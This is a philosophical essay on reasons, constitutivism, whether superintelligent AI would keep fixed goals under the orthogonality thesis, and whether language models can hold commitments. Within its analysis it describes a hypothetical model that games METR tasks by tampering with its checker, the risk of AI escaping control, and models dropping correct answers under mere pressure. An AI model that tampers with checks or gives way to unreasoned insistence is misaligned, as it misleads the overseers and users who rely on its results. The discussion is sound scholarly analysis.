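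### Reasons that don't depend on motives

Scanlon, an externalist, answers Williams in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He discusses an example from Williams's later work, in which a husband treats his wife badly and sees no reason to stop. Williams is willing to call the husband inconsiderate but not to say that he has a reason to treat her better. Scanlon objects that an inconsiderate person fails to respond to considerations that ought to count with him. If those considerations aren't reasons for the husband, it is hard to see why ignoring them is a fault. Williams might reply that "inconsiderate" only describes how the husband affects other people, but we don't call tigers inconsiderate, even though they affect people badly too.

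Externalists can also appeal to non-moral cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who will travel to Israel in six months and will then regret not knowing Hebrew. She seems to have a reason to study it now, even if she doesn't yet care about her future regret. The case makes internalism harder to defend for those willing to be sceptical about morality, since they would have to be sceptical about prudence too.

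Reasons for belief also seem to support externalism. If a husband has strong evidence that his wife is unfaithful, he has a reason to believe it, however much he wants not to. An internalist can reply that belief aims at truth, while action aims at satisfying some desire. But an externalist would reject that description of action.

Externalists have a harder time explaining why a reason belongs to a particular person. If a man wants chocolate ice cream, his desire explains why he has a reason to buy it and his friend doesn't. A reason that applies to everyone, whatever they want, can't be explained this way. Some externalists appeal instead to the value of what is at stake, such as the child's health. This explains well why the dose is a reason for anyone at the counter to refuse. But if reasons had no connection with motives, people would do what they had reason to do only by luck. Scanlon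 can answer that wanting something often consists in seeing it as worth having or doing, so people who recognise a reason usually acquire a motive too, though the compliant pharmacist may be an exception.

### A game nobody can leave

Constitutivists hold that some norms get their authority from what it is to be an agent, which is something every agent shares. The rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play chess. But Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, explains that constitutivists want to derive morality and rationality from an activity we can't avoid.

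In her later work, Korsgaard describes this activity as making oneself into a unified agent. People have many conflicting impulses, and she thinks a movement is a person's own action only if the person as a whole produces it, and not just one of the impulses. On her view, a person has to govern herself by stable principles to act at all.

David Velleman attributes a more modest aim to agents. He thinks they want to know what they are doing, and so tend to do what makes sense to them. A man who forgets why he came into the kitchen, for example, stops until he remembers. Velleman calls his view a "fainthearted externalism", because it doesn't make reasons depend on desires that differ between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still counts it as a form of internalism, since it relies on an inclination that every agent has. If constitutivism works, it satisfies Williams's condition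 and gives everyone the same basic reasons.

David Enoch attacked this strategy in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). He imagines a *shmagent*, who is very like an agent but lacks the aim that constitutivists attribute to every agent. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that he can't act without trying to constitute himself, he replies, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." Enoch argues that the aims of agency could bind us only if we had a reason to be agents, just as the rules of chess give a person a reason to move her bishop diagonally only if she has a reason to play. The reason to be agents would have to come from somewhere else.

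Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, agency includes all our other activities, since anyone who plays chess, gives it up or does something else on purpose is acting. Second, nobody can step outside agency to ask whether it is worth taking part in, as a player can with chess, because asking for reasons is itself something that agents do. A shmagent who really wants a reason is therefore already an agent, and if he is indifferent to reasons, his speech means no more than the same noises from a trained parrot. People can still choose to stop being agents, by suicide for instance, but they are weighing reasons when they decide whether to do so.

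Enoch also suggests that someone might take part in agency half-heartedly, without accepting its aims as his own. People can do this in chess, where a man with a gun to his head may make legal moves without caring whether he wins. But he is pretending to play in order to stay alive, and Ferrero points out that pretending is a genuine action. So nobody can act while merely pretending to be an agent.

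This is a convincing answer to the shmagent who joins the debate, but it is less clear that it gives the norms of agency any authority. Kant denied that we have a right to a concept just because we can't think otherwise, and we could likewise deny that these norms have authority just because we can't stop asking for reasons. Ferrero would answer that a person who asks why she should do something is asking for a reason, and nothing else would count as an answer, so he isn't describing a psychological compulsion like an obsessive thought. But even if she must care about reasons of some kind, it doesn't follow that she must care about children's livers.

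Ferrero admits that he hasn't derived any particular moral norms from agency, and that agents might turn out, by their own standards, to have no reason to be agents. Someone who discovered this would have a reason to immediately stop responding to reasons, but anything she did about it would be another response to a reason.

*New Shmagency Worries* (2019) accepts that it is self-defeating for an agent to become a shmagent, but argues that constitutivists have overlooked shmagents who are already outside agency when they consider whether to be agents. Ferrero would deny that anyone outside agency can consider a question. That is plausible if an agent is just someone who can give and ask for reasons, but much less plausible on Korsgaard's richer account, since a creature might weigh its options well without trying to unify itself. Ferrero allows for this, but treats it as an objection to one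 theory of agency and not to constitutivism in general. Nobody can escape agency if constitutivists include little in the idea of it, but then few norms follow. Including enough to support morality makes it easier for a person to say that she isn't that sort of agent and doesn't mind not being one.

*The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that Enoch's objection is much weaker than people have thought, because philosophers on both sides are wrong about where agency's norm gets its authority. But a constitutivist who finds a better source for that authority still has to show what the norm requires.

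### The pharmacist who sees the error

What does this debate imply for the compliant pharmacist? Here are three claims about him, which follow a puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts at the centre of the subject:

- He has a reason to refuse only if refusing would serve something he wants.
- It is wrong for him to fill the prescription only if he has a reason not to.
- It is wrong for him to fill it, whatever he wants.

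If refusing would serve nothing the pharmacist wants, these claims can't all be true. Externalists deny that his reasons depend on what he wants, so they must explain in some other way why the dose is a reason for him. In a 1972 paper, Philippa Foot denied that wrongdoers must have a reason to act differently. On that view, the pharmacist does wrong but has no reason to care, much as a rude guest may have no reason to care about etiquette. Gilbert Harman instead made moral duties depend partly on people's motives. This is the hardest of the three answers to accept, because the pharmacist could then free himself of his duty to the child by becoming more callous.

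Constitutivists can try to keep all three claims by finding something that every agent wants. But Velleman's pharmacist may understand himself as a man who avoids trouble with doctors, so filling the prescription makes sense to him. Korsgaard has to explain how anyone can blame the pharmacist if a person who acts badly isn't really acting. She answers that a defective action is still an action, just as a house with a leaking roof is still a house. Her answer makes him blameworthy, but he may be content to be a defective agent.

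Most real pharmacists are less of a problem for Williams because they care about their patients, or at least about their own reputations. He later suggested that blame can work by giving someone a reason he would otherwise lack. If the compliant pharmacist wants his colleagues' respect, their readiness to blame him gives him a reason to refuse. But they would blame him because the dose might hurt the child, so the danger to her was already a reason for him to refuse.

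The externalists therefore describe the indifferent pharmacist best. Williams is still right that calling him irrational may add nothing to calling him callous, and that no argument may ever move him. Korsgaard's point about irrationality applies better to a pharmacist who cares about the child but loses his nerve when he thinks of the doctor's temper. A colleague might persuade that pharmacist by offering to make the telephone call herself, but she would have to take the bottle away from the indifferent one.

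## Intelligence as power and intelligence as the ability to be right

The indifferent pharmacist may be very intelligent. He may know exactly which doctors complain and which inspectors check the records, and use this knowledge to stay out of trouble for thirty years. He has plenty of intelligence in the sense of skill at getting what one wants. But where the child's liver is concerned, he has stopped using intelligence in the other sense, the ability to work out what is right and to change course when one is wrong.

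Moynihan, a historian of ideas, thinks our expectations of superintelligent machines depend on which of these views we hold. A machine that only gets better at achieving its aims might have any aims, whereas one that gets better at being right might discover that its aims are bad. He takes the contrast from *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), in which the philosopher Reza Negarestani uses German idealism to ask what it would take to build an artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities.

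### Two senses of "possible"

Moynihan thinks that people who ask what kinds of mind are possible confuse two senses of "possible". We can mean that a thing is able to exist or happen, or that it is consistent with certain rules. Anyone can push a bishop along a row of the chessboard, but that isn't a possible move under the rules of chess. Similarly, a doctor can write 3,000 mg on a prescription for a 20 kg child, but under the dosing rule that can't be the correct dose.

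We can't work out what the rules allow from a record of what has happened. We could define "sadist" by listing all the sadists there are or by giving the criteria a person must meet, but we need the criteria to tell whether we listed someone by mistake. Likewise, when we say that a child ought not to misuse a word, we aren't reporting how she uses it, and what we say also covers sentences she will never utter. Moynihan concludes that a standard keeps its meaning and its claim on us however rarely anyone meets it. This is close to Butler's point that conscience keeps its authority when people disobey it.

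Moynihan also claims that consistency under rules is prior to bare capacities. Anyone who says that some strange mind could exist is making a claim that has to fit with other claims and may be mistaken. So we can't talk about bare capacities without already distinguishing correct claims from incorrect ones. He is right about our talk, but the capacities themselves don't depend on it, just as volcanoes could erupt long before anyone could correctly say that they could.

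### What the optimists and the pessimists share

Moynihan accuses both the old optimists and the modern pessimists of reducing what is right to what exists. Many ancient and medieval thinkers accepted the *principle of plenitude*, that every genuine possibility is realised at some time. If nothing that ought to exist is missing, the world is as just as it could be. Leibniz's optimism belongs to this tradition, and Hegel's remark that what is actual is rational can sound like part of it. Modern pessimists deny that the world is just but still measure ideas by what exists. For them, calling something justified only means that it exists, spreads and wins. Neither group can say that the world ought to be different from how it is.

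The best example is the Marquis de Sade, whom Moynihan discusses in *Cosmic Fichteanism vs Cosmic Sadism*. In a 1795 book, Sade observed that nature would not notice if the human race died out. He inferred that destruction is a law of nature and that "nothing that destroys can be criminal". Moynihan answers that Sade has not escaped the old belief in a moral universe, since only someone who still expects nature to give moral instructions would follow its wasteful example. If being produced by nature doesn't make a thing good, then nature's example doesn't make destruction good either.

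This charge works well against Sade, but Moynihan extends it to much of continental philosophy since Kant, from Schelling to Gilles Deleuze. He even sees a symptom in academic titles that use "temporalities" rather than "temporality". Using plurals is weak evidence that someone has given up the distinction between better and worse judgments, and a philosopher can value new concepts without believing that all of them are justified.

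### Reason and extinction

The principle of plenitude also made human extinction hard to take seriously. In the 1680s, Bernard de Fontenelle held that no species could perish completely, because it would reappear on another world. Denis Diderot thought that if humanity were annihilated, a two-legged animal called man would return after hundreds of millions of years.

According to Moynihan, theologians began to undermine this confidence in the late Middle Ages. To stress God's freedom, they argued that he could have made nature quite differently and that reason can't prove how it must be. Later thinkers dropped the theology but kept the idea that nature need not conform to reason. If we accept this idea, we have no assurance that reasoning beings will survive or come back. A comet could destroy even a species that reasoned perfectly, because being right would not protect it.

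The pessimists were slow to see this. Sade expected nature to replace us with new creatures, and Schopenhauer, who called ours the worst of all possible worlds, also wrote that nothing is ever really lost. Moynihan explains that a catastrophe always happens to someone, so a universe that is always as cruel as possible must always contain victims.

Moynihan himself thinks extinction would be an absolute loss. He borrows Fichte's idea of a summons and interprets the apparent silence of the rest of the universe as a call to protect intelligence. He argues that we can't measure the worth of our principles by how often anyone lives up to them, so we can't measure the loss of everyone who could live up to them either.

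This doesn't follow. If the dosing rule is correct however few pharmacists obey it, it would still be correct if there were none. So Moynihan's premise implies that extinction would not change reason's authority. To show that extinction would be a tragedy, he needs a further claim, for instance that it is good for someone to respond to reasons, or that human lives are worth living.

Moynihan also argues that people who welcome extinction aren't entitled to the idea of extinction, because humanity acquired it only by taking responsibility for its own thinking. But people may use an idea without sharing the commitments of those who developed it. Atheists, for example, may use the idea of an indifferent nature, which on his own account we owe partly to theologians.

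### Negarestani's artificial child

*Intelligence and Spirit* follows the education of an imagined artificial child, which Negarestani names Kanzi after a bonobo who learned to communicate with symbols. The child acquires mental abilities one at a time, starting with perception, and later learns a language from others who correct it and whom it learns to correct. Words such as "possible" and "must" come at the beginning of its curriculum, because it can't understand a rule without some grasp of what would be right in cases that haven't arisen.

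Like Brandom, Negarestani thinks that nobody can have a mind without earning the status of a thinker among others. More data alone would not give Kanzi that status. A system might predict what happens next far better than we do, but Negarestani denies that prediction is explanation. He thinks general intelligence also requires the ability to select what matters.

From this account of mind Negarestani draws a conclusion about superintelligence. With Moynihan's help, we can reconstruct the argument as follows:

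1. A system represents an objective world only if it can distinguish correct representations of that world from incorrect ones.
2. To do this, it has to treat its standards as separate from its own past performance, so that it can find that performance mistaken.
3. A system with the full range of human conceptual abilities can question any of its norms in this way, including those that set its goals.
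4. So such a system has no fixed goals, whatever goal its builders gave it.

A superintelligence would have at least these abilities. Negarestani therefore says that it would have "neither indelible norms nor fixed goals", even if somebody had built it to make as many paperclips as possible. Moynihan infers that fears of an immensely capable machine with a trivial or monstrous goal are probably exaggerated.

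### Any intelligence with any goal

The paperclip machine comes from Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine might aim only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi. Bostrom thinks such a machine would probably be easier to build than one with human values. He allows a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which may not stay intelligent for long.

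Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone would support Bostrom's thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a machine could have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or it could be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

Bostrom also concedes that there may be more to rationality than intelligence in his sense. He cites Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over the slightest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man may still be excellent at planning. Bostrom could likewise say that Negarestani describes a fully *rational* agent, while his own thesis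 is about agents that are good at achieving their goals.

Moynihan objects that Bostrom's fears follow directly from his definition of intelligence. If being intelligent means being good at achieving goals, then the most intelligent thing we can imagine is one that achieves some goal as fully as possible. But a machine that fits this definition could exist, and refusing to call it intelligent would not make it less dangerous.

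The contrast between power and the ability to be right is also less sharp than Moynihan suggests. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Having made them, it might use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. It has to be right about paperclips to succeed, just as the clever pharmacist has to be right about doctors and inspectors. So power on a large scale requires a good deal of accuracy, but Bostrom's definition leaves out being right about which goals are worth pursuing.

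### Two meanings of intelligence in one argument

Bostrom's thesis is part of a well-known argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) state the argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

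Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true on a suitable reading, but that "intelligence" changes meaning between them. When people predict that machines will escape our control, they imagine something that thinks as we do, but better, in virtually every field. Müller and Cannon call this *general intelligence*. In the orthogonality thesis, the word means only *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. The argument is therefore invalid, like the argument that money is safe beside a river because money is safe in a bank and a river has banks.

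If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, Müller and Cannon doubt the orthogonality thesis, because a general intelligence could reflect on its goals, as people do when they sometimes change their goals and act accordingly. They doubt that the machine would escape our control if the word means instrumental intelligence in both. A chess program can beat every human player even though it has no information about anything outside the board, not even what the pieces look like.

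A defender of the argument should take "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence across nearly all fields, not just in chess. To achieve its goals in a world full of people, a machine would have to understand people, including their moral opinions. Müller and Cannon suggest that such a machine would almost certainly understand ethical reflection too. Perhaps it would, but understanding what people think is wrong doesn't commit anyone to avoiding it. A confidence trickster, for example, understands his victims' scruples very well and exploits them. The argument can therefore survive with a single meaning of "intelligence".

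Müller and Cannon still usefully point out that if we defend the prediction of a superintelligence by imagining a better version of ourselves, we can't ignore that we sometimes reconsider our aims. They also accept that a purely instrumental system could do severe damage if people designed or used it badly.

### From being able to revise a goal to revising it

Negarestani's argument is weakest where it moves from a system's ability to question any of its goals to the conclusion that it has no fixed goals. A goal may be fixed in the sense that the system can't change it, or only in the sense that the system never does. A woman who has belonged to the same church for sixty years may have been able to leave all along, and may have seriously considered it more than once. Her faith would then be fixed only in the second sense. Similarly, a machine that makes paperclips for a million years could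 be able to question and change its goal, but never change it.

Müller and Cannon list the ways in which an intelligent agent might keep a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or never do so. It might reflect and leave them unchanged, or revise them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. But this shows only that intelligence is compatible with changing one's goals, and Negarestani needs to show that great intelligence is incompatible with keeping them.

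Müller and Cannon observe that people often reconsider a goal because it conflicts with another. A doctor who wants both to finish early and to avoid harming patients has to decide which matters more. A machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips would have no such conflict. It could consider adopting another goal, but if it judged that change by how many paperclips would result, it would usually reject the change. Bostrom predicts that most agents would protect their final goals because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has it later.

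He describes several exceptions. An agent might make honesty one of its final goals so that others will trust it, or it might already want to become compassionate. People who decide to have a child may expect to come to love the child for its own sake. In most of these cases, the agent's existing goals give it a reason to change. The cases show that final goals can change, but not that they change for the better.

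Negarestani could reply that I have left out the standards of reasoning itself. A machine that understands the world already cares whether its beliefs are true and consistent, and it can ask whether paperclips are worth making as well as how many it has made. It can ask this, but a plan to turn every hospital into paperclips may be consistent and rest on true beliefs about hospitals. Constitutivists face a similar difficulty when they try to derive particular moral norms from what it is to be an agent. To reject the plan, the machine would have to recognise that patients matter and be moved by this. Recognition alone is not enough, since the compliant pharmacist recognises the danger to the child and complies anyway.

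I think there is a better argument for Negarestani's conclusion. A goal contains concepts, and an agent that learns a great deal has to revise its concepts. Suppose the machine discovers how to make objects that hold paper together by static electricity, and has to decide whether they are paperclips. The people who wrote the goal never considered the question, and the machine's past successes don't settle it, just as Kripke's past sums didn't settle whether he meant plus or quus. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent may have to restate its goal when its basic picture of the world changes. If this happens often enough, what the machine pursues may depend on many judgments that its original goal didn't determine.

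So even a single-minded machine would need to do some of what Kanzi does. But it could make all these judgments in whatever way leads to more objects that hold paper together. It could revise its concept of a paperclip without becoming interested in people.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people go from claiming that intelligent machines *could* have hostile goals to claiming that they probably will. Bostrom's thesis supports only the weaker claim, so it would survive if most intelligent systems improved their goals and only a few did not. To refute it, Negarestani's argument would have to show that no such system could keep its goal, and it doesn't show that. The argument might still give us some reason to think that reflective machines are less likely than simple ones to keep foolish goals, though how much less would depend on how people build them.

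### Minds that need not share our norms

David Roden, a British philosopher who wrote *Posthuman Life* (2014), raises a more radical doubt. Negarestani derives his constraints on future minds from an account of what human thinkers do when they make claims and correct each other. Roden objects that our technological descendants may be so different from us that they do neither, and need not share our norms. He thinks we could find out what they would be like only by making them or becoming them.

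Moynihan adopts Roden's phrase "posthuman possibility space" but thinks the space has limits. He says there may be far more kinds of intelligence than the human kind, but any intelligible talk about them presupposes some grasp of right and wrong judgments. He infers that this restricts which minds are possible.

This reply again treats rules for our claims as rules for the things we make claims about. When geologists describe a volcano, they have to follow rules of evidence and consistency, but those rules don't apply to the volcano. Moynihan has shown that *we* must distinguish correct from incorrect claims about posthuman minds, not that posthuman minds must do so themselves.

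He could say instead that if nothing could count as a mistake for some system, we would have no reason to call it a mind. That is more plausible, since a belief that couldn't be false would hardly be a belief. But it gives him less than he wants, because a system could have its own standards, and correct itself by them, without sharing any of ours beyond what belief requires. And if a system had no standards at all, Roden could agree not to call it a mind and still warn us about what it might do, since things without beliefs, such as hurricanes, can also be dangerous.

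### More intelligence, but more of what?

Moynihan's main opponent is Nick Land, a British philosopher who thinks intelligence has no purpose except its own growth. Land calls this the "will-to-think", and Moynihan quotes his claim that it is "the entirety of what a seed-AI has to be". A seed AI is a simple system that improves itself until it is far more capable than its makers.

Like Negarestani, Land rejects the orthogonality thesis. According to *Book Review*, an essay on his *Xenosystems*, the will-to-think includes reflection on one's own values. An agent that refuses to reflect on them is choosing to be stupid, and it would probably lose a fight with one that reflects. So Land doesn't expect a superintelligence to spend its time making paperclips. The reviewer, who used to work on AI safety, thinks this argument defeats loose versions of the thesis, which assume that intelligence should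 serve the values people already have.

The argument is less effective against Bostrom's version. He agrees that agents with many different goals would try to become more intelligent, but he thinks this is because intelligence is useful for achieving those goals. When it stops being useful, an agent may give it up. A young sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. Even if the reflective agents did win every fight, this would show only which agents survive, and the winners might have terrible values.

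Negarestani criticises Land from the other side. In a deliberately rude talk, *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, 2025), he suggests that Land's position has become immune to reasons. *Skeletal Frameworks Against Abject Rot* (Triple Ampersand, 2020) adds that Land's supposedly inhuman future still depends on an image of the human being as a despot. Moynihan similarly suspects that we can learn more about people than about machines from the horror in such visions.

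A simpler difficulty for Land is that intelligence can't seek its own increase unless something counts as an increase. For example, the research organisation METR estimates an AI system's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. Suppose a model completes most of the longer tasks only by cheating, for instance by tampering with the program that checks its work. Its time horizon will be much longer if METR counts cheating as success than if it counts it as failure.

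Both figures would describe the same model. To choose between them, we have to decide what the model was supposed to do. Cheating counts as success if the goal was to get the task marked as complete, but not if the goal was to do the work. Land can't avoid this choice by saying he is interested only in power, because power is always the power to do something, and we need a standard to tell whether anyone has done it. Bostrom is better placed, since his definition takes the standard from whatever goal the agent has.

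This supports Moynihan's claim that a record of outputs doesn't by itself settle what counts as success. But here METR supplies the standard, as an inspector would if he tested the pharmacy cabinet with a hundred prescriptions and reported how often it locked correctly. The cabinet itself has no idea of a correct dose. The model in the example is far more capable than the cabinet, but we couldn't learn from either figure whether it recognises any difference between doing a task and getting credit for it. A model might cheat because it recognises no such difference, or it might recognise the difference and cheat anyway, as the compliant pharmacist fills a prescription he knows is wrong.

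## Whether language models can hold commitments

A language model that cheats on a test may also, when asked, write a sensible paragraph on why cheating is wrong. When a person says that cheating is wrong and then cheats, others can hold her to her words. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can hold a language model to its words, mostly because they disagree about what it takes to be bound by one's words.

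Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text by adjusting billions of numbers, called its *weights*, to improve its predictions. They then adjust the weights further using sample conversations, tasks with checkable answers and people's ratings of its replies, so that replies that score well become more likely.

Suppose a fifth pharmacy installs such a model at its counter. A mother types that her child weighs 20 kg, and the model gives a dose of 300 mg. She asks why, and it gives the rule of 15 mg per kilogram. She rechecks the scale and types 25 kg, and the model outputs an apology and a new dose of 375 mg. An onlooker could keep score of this exchange as she could of the telephone call between the pharmacist and the doctor. But the onlooker might be making a mistake, since a ventriloquist's dummy can also seem to make a claim, defend it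 and take it back.

### A simulation of assertion

The article "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" denies that large language models (LLMs) belong in the space of reasons that Sellars described. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, defends the article and takes its conclusion further. The argument starts from Brandom's view that sentences get their meaning from the practice of giving reasons. To understand a sentence, a speaker must therefore be answerable for it as well as produce it at the right moments.

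On this view, models only conform to the patterns in people's inferences, and anyone who concludes from a model's fluency that it follows the rules of inference falls back into regularism. Models may learn which words usually follow which, but Sambrotta thinks this is mastery of a different kind of norm. When parents correct a child who calls grass red, they take her to have committed herself to something. Sambrotta thinks nothing like this happens when engineers tune a model, even if people's ratings guide the tuning.

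The pharmacy's model would therefore only simulate an assertion when it answers 300 mg. Sambrotta calls such outputs "degenerate speech acts". He draws on J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher who studied how speech acts misfire. For example, a passer-by with no authority doesn't name a ship by smashing a bottle against it. Sambrotta thinks a model's assertions misfire because there is no agent to take on the commitment.

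A simulation of something may or may not be an instance of it. A simulated storm is not a storm, but a simulated addition that gives the right sum seems to be an addition. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) treats reasoning like addition, because models manage many reasoning tasks without the symbolic reasoning that people had thought necessary. That may be right about reasoning, but Sambrotta's point about assertion could still hold, because a simulated assertion may be more like an actor's promise on stage to repay a loan, which has all the outward features of a promise but creates no obligation.

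Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, go further than Sambrotta. They argue that a model lacks the intentions that would give its words meaning, though readers can still get true beliefs and even knowledge from those words. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, answers such arguments with the example of somebody absent-mindedly scribbling "It's raining" on a note, without meaning to tell anyone anything. A passer-by can still read the note as information about the weather and act on it.

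The passer-by in Leighton's example reads the note as English, and would have learned the opposite if it had contained the word "not". This makes the note different from a puddle, which can show people that it has rained but doesn't mean anything. So the example suggests that words can have a meaning in use without a suitable intention behind them. This isn't enough to make the model a speaker, however, because the sentences in a phrasebook also have meanings and nobody has asserted them. Poibeau makes a related point in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, that a model may refer to the right things and still produce falsehoods about them, so he turns from reference to commitment and accountability.

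### Simonelli's argument

Ryan Simonelli defends the opposite view in "Sapience without sentience", which appeared in the *Asian Journal of Philosophy* in April 2026. He also relies on the idea that meaning is inferential role. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To have a concept is to master the inferential role of some expression, that is, to know what follows from it, what would justify it and what it rules out.
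2. Training on nothing but text can in principle be enough for mastering an inferential role.
3. This is true of every concept, including those, such as "red", that people normally learn with the help of their senses.
4. Anything that has the concepts it uses understands what it is saying, and is to that extent sapient.
5. So a language model could in principle be sapient, whatever it is talking about.

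Simonelli doesn't mention feeling in his argument, so a model might be sapient without being sentient. He accepts that all the sapient beings we know are also sentient. His claim is about what is possible, and it may turn out to be true only of future models.

The third premise is fairly easy to defend, though it sounds the least likely. A woman who has been blind from birth can know that scarlet things are red, that nothing is red and green all over, and that ripe tomatoes are usually red, so it would be strange to say that she doesn't understand the word "red". She can't make one of the moves Sellars described, from seeing a red thing to saying that it is red, but she can ask someone who sees. A model can likewise take in a photograph or a reading from a scale if someone connects the equipment, as developers now often do.

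Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, also uses Brandom's account to argue that machines can be rational agents. He argues that the extreme complexity of the neural networks they are built on doesn't rule this out, and that any system that can offer reasons and respond to requests for them belongs among reasoners. Sambrotta could accept this and still deny that language models can do either.

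The trouble for Simonelli is that "master" has two senses. In the weaker sense, a model has mastered the role of "red" if it reliably draws the right conclusions. In the stronger sense, it has mastered the role only if those conclusions bind it, so that when it calls a tomato red and denies that the tomato is coloured, it has done something wrong and not just unusual. Text may well be enough for the weaker kind of mastery, but Brandom's sapience requires the stronger kind.

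Simonelli could answer that other people make a commitment binding, since a man who took the queen's shilling became a soldier without deciding to. But a horse that picked up the shilling would not have enlisted. Others could already hold the man to commitments, and a model would need whatever made that possible.

### Where an ability comes from

Sambrotta thinks that a model could not learn to hold commitments from its training, because the norms that guide its learning are "fundamentally statistical". Most of the case against the models depends on this premise, which is weaker than it looks.

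A language model is trained to predict the next word, but it may learn other abilities in order to do so. Suppose that it has to predict the next word after "at 15 mg per kilogram, a child of 23 kg should get". If no text in its training contains this sentence, a record of which words usually follow which won't help, but multiplication will. Training strengthens whatever improves the prediction, and that may include a way of multiplying. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, whether or not they argued validly, yet people can argue validly.

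The description also fits only the first stage of training. A later stage rewards the correct answer, however rare that answer is. If, as before, a misprint had convinced every pharmacist in the country that 15 times 20 is 3,000, a model that learned only to predict what pharmacists write would learn to print 3,000. But if its developers then gave it sums to do and rewarded it only when its answers matched a calculator's, it would learn to print 300, even though nobody had ever written that answer.

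So a statistical method can produce an ability to get things right. Sambrotta can still say that getting things right is only conformity, as in Husserl's calculating machine, and that a model has to respond to norms *as norms*. That is a fair requirement, but it makes the statistics irrelevant to the argument, because a system that learned in a different way could also merely conform.

The origin of a thing sometimes matters to what it is. A perfect copy of a coin is a forgery because it didn't come from the mint, and Millikan thinks that the purposes of a creature's inner states depend on their history. But a man could swim even if he got the ability from an operation rather than from lessons. Brandom's two statuses seem to differ in this respect. Someone's entitlement to a claim often depends on the past, such as a pharmacist's years at pharmacy school, but her ability to make a claim at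 all seems, like the ability to swim, not to depend on how she got it.

Even philosophers who give a system's history a large role shouldn't count that history against language models. The pharmacy cabinet failed Dretske's test because it never learned anything. A model would come much closer to passing if its training had strengthened a response to large doses because that response was a good guide to overdoses.

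Sellars's children begin by conforming to norms. They come to respond to them as norms, and so become speakers, as they learn to correct other people and themselves. Models already do something similar. Developers use some models to grade the answers of others, and the model at the counter will usually object if the mother types that her 20 kg child needs 3,000 mg. Paolo Monti, who follows Habermas, thinks that a proper partner in discussion must also be able to reflect on her own norms and change course, while a chatbot's behaviour only adapts to what users type. A pharmacist may treat the next parent differently after an angry parent persuades her that she has been too quick to refuse. The model at the counter might print exactly the resolution she would make, but its weights would not change, and it would apply the old policy to the next customer.

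Mohiz Muhammad (2026) tried a small test of this kind on an answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. He pushed the model into using morally loaded words, then stipulated an empirical finding that contradicted one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but he found that it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". One answer from one model is very little evidence, and people don't cleanly own their withdrawals either, as when a doctor says that the pharmacist misread his handwriting. But the test is sensible, because it checks what happens to a speaker's other claims when she has to give one up.

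A better version would also vary the quality of the challenge. If the mother types only "Are you sure?" and the model withdraws its answer of 300 mg, as language models have often done under such pressure, it is responding to her doubt even though she has given no reason for it. If it changes its answer when she reports a different weight but keeps it when she merely insists, it at least behaves like someone keeping track of their entitlements, whatever inside it produces that behaviour.

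### Whether a rating is a punishment

Parents show children the right way to use a word, and they also approve or disapprove of how the children use it. In Brandom's story, the community beats people who enter the hut without a leaf. Does anything in a language model's training play the role of this approval and punishment?

Gubelmann argues that language models take part in some norm-governed practices because of the feedback they get from people. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) rejects this argument and treats the resemblance between a reward signal and a reason as superficial. It holds that participants in a practice need experience and accountability, while a model is only something that participants use.

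When a rater marks down an answer of 3,000 mg, a program changes the model's weights to make answers like it less likely. Nobody has explained to the model what was wrong, and the model can't object that the rater misread the child's body weight. A four-year-old whose parents correct her can ask why and argue. A one-year-old can't do either, but her training in the language has already begun. So a rating looks like correction at the very start of an upbringing, before there is anybody to hold to account. This resemblance isn't enough to support Gubelmann's conclusion, but it does mean that *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* can't dismiss the process just because it isn't yet an exchange of reasons.

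An earlier paper, Sambrotta's *If God Looked Into AIs* (2023), gives a different reason for thinking that models can't be sanctioned. *Nature* and two bodies that advise scientific journals had called for a ban on naming ChatGPT as an author, arguing that such systems "cannot take responsibility" for what they write, even if they can contribute to science. Sambrotta thinks the editors conceded too much. He argues that speakers have to follow rules, that they learn to do so through praise and blame, and that praise and blame work only on something that can appreciate reward and punishment. He thinks machines can't, and concludes that they don't use language at all.

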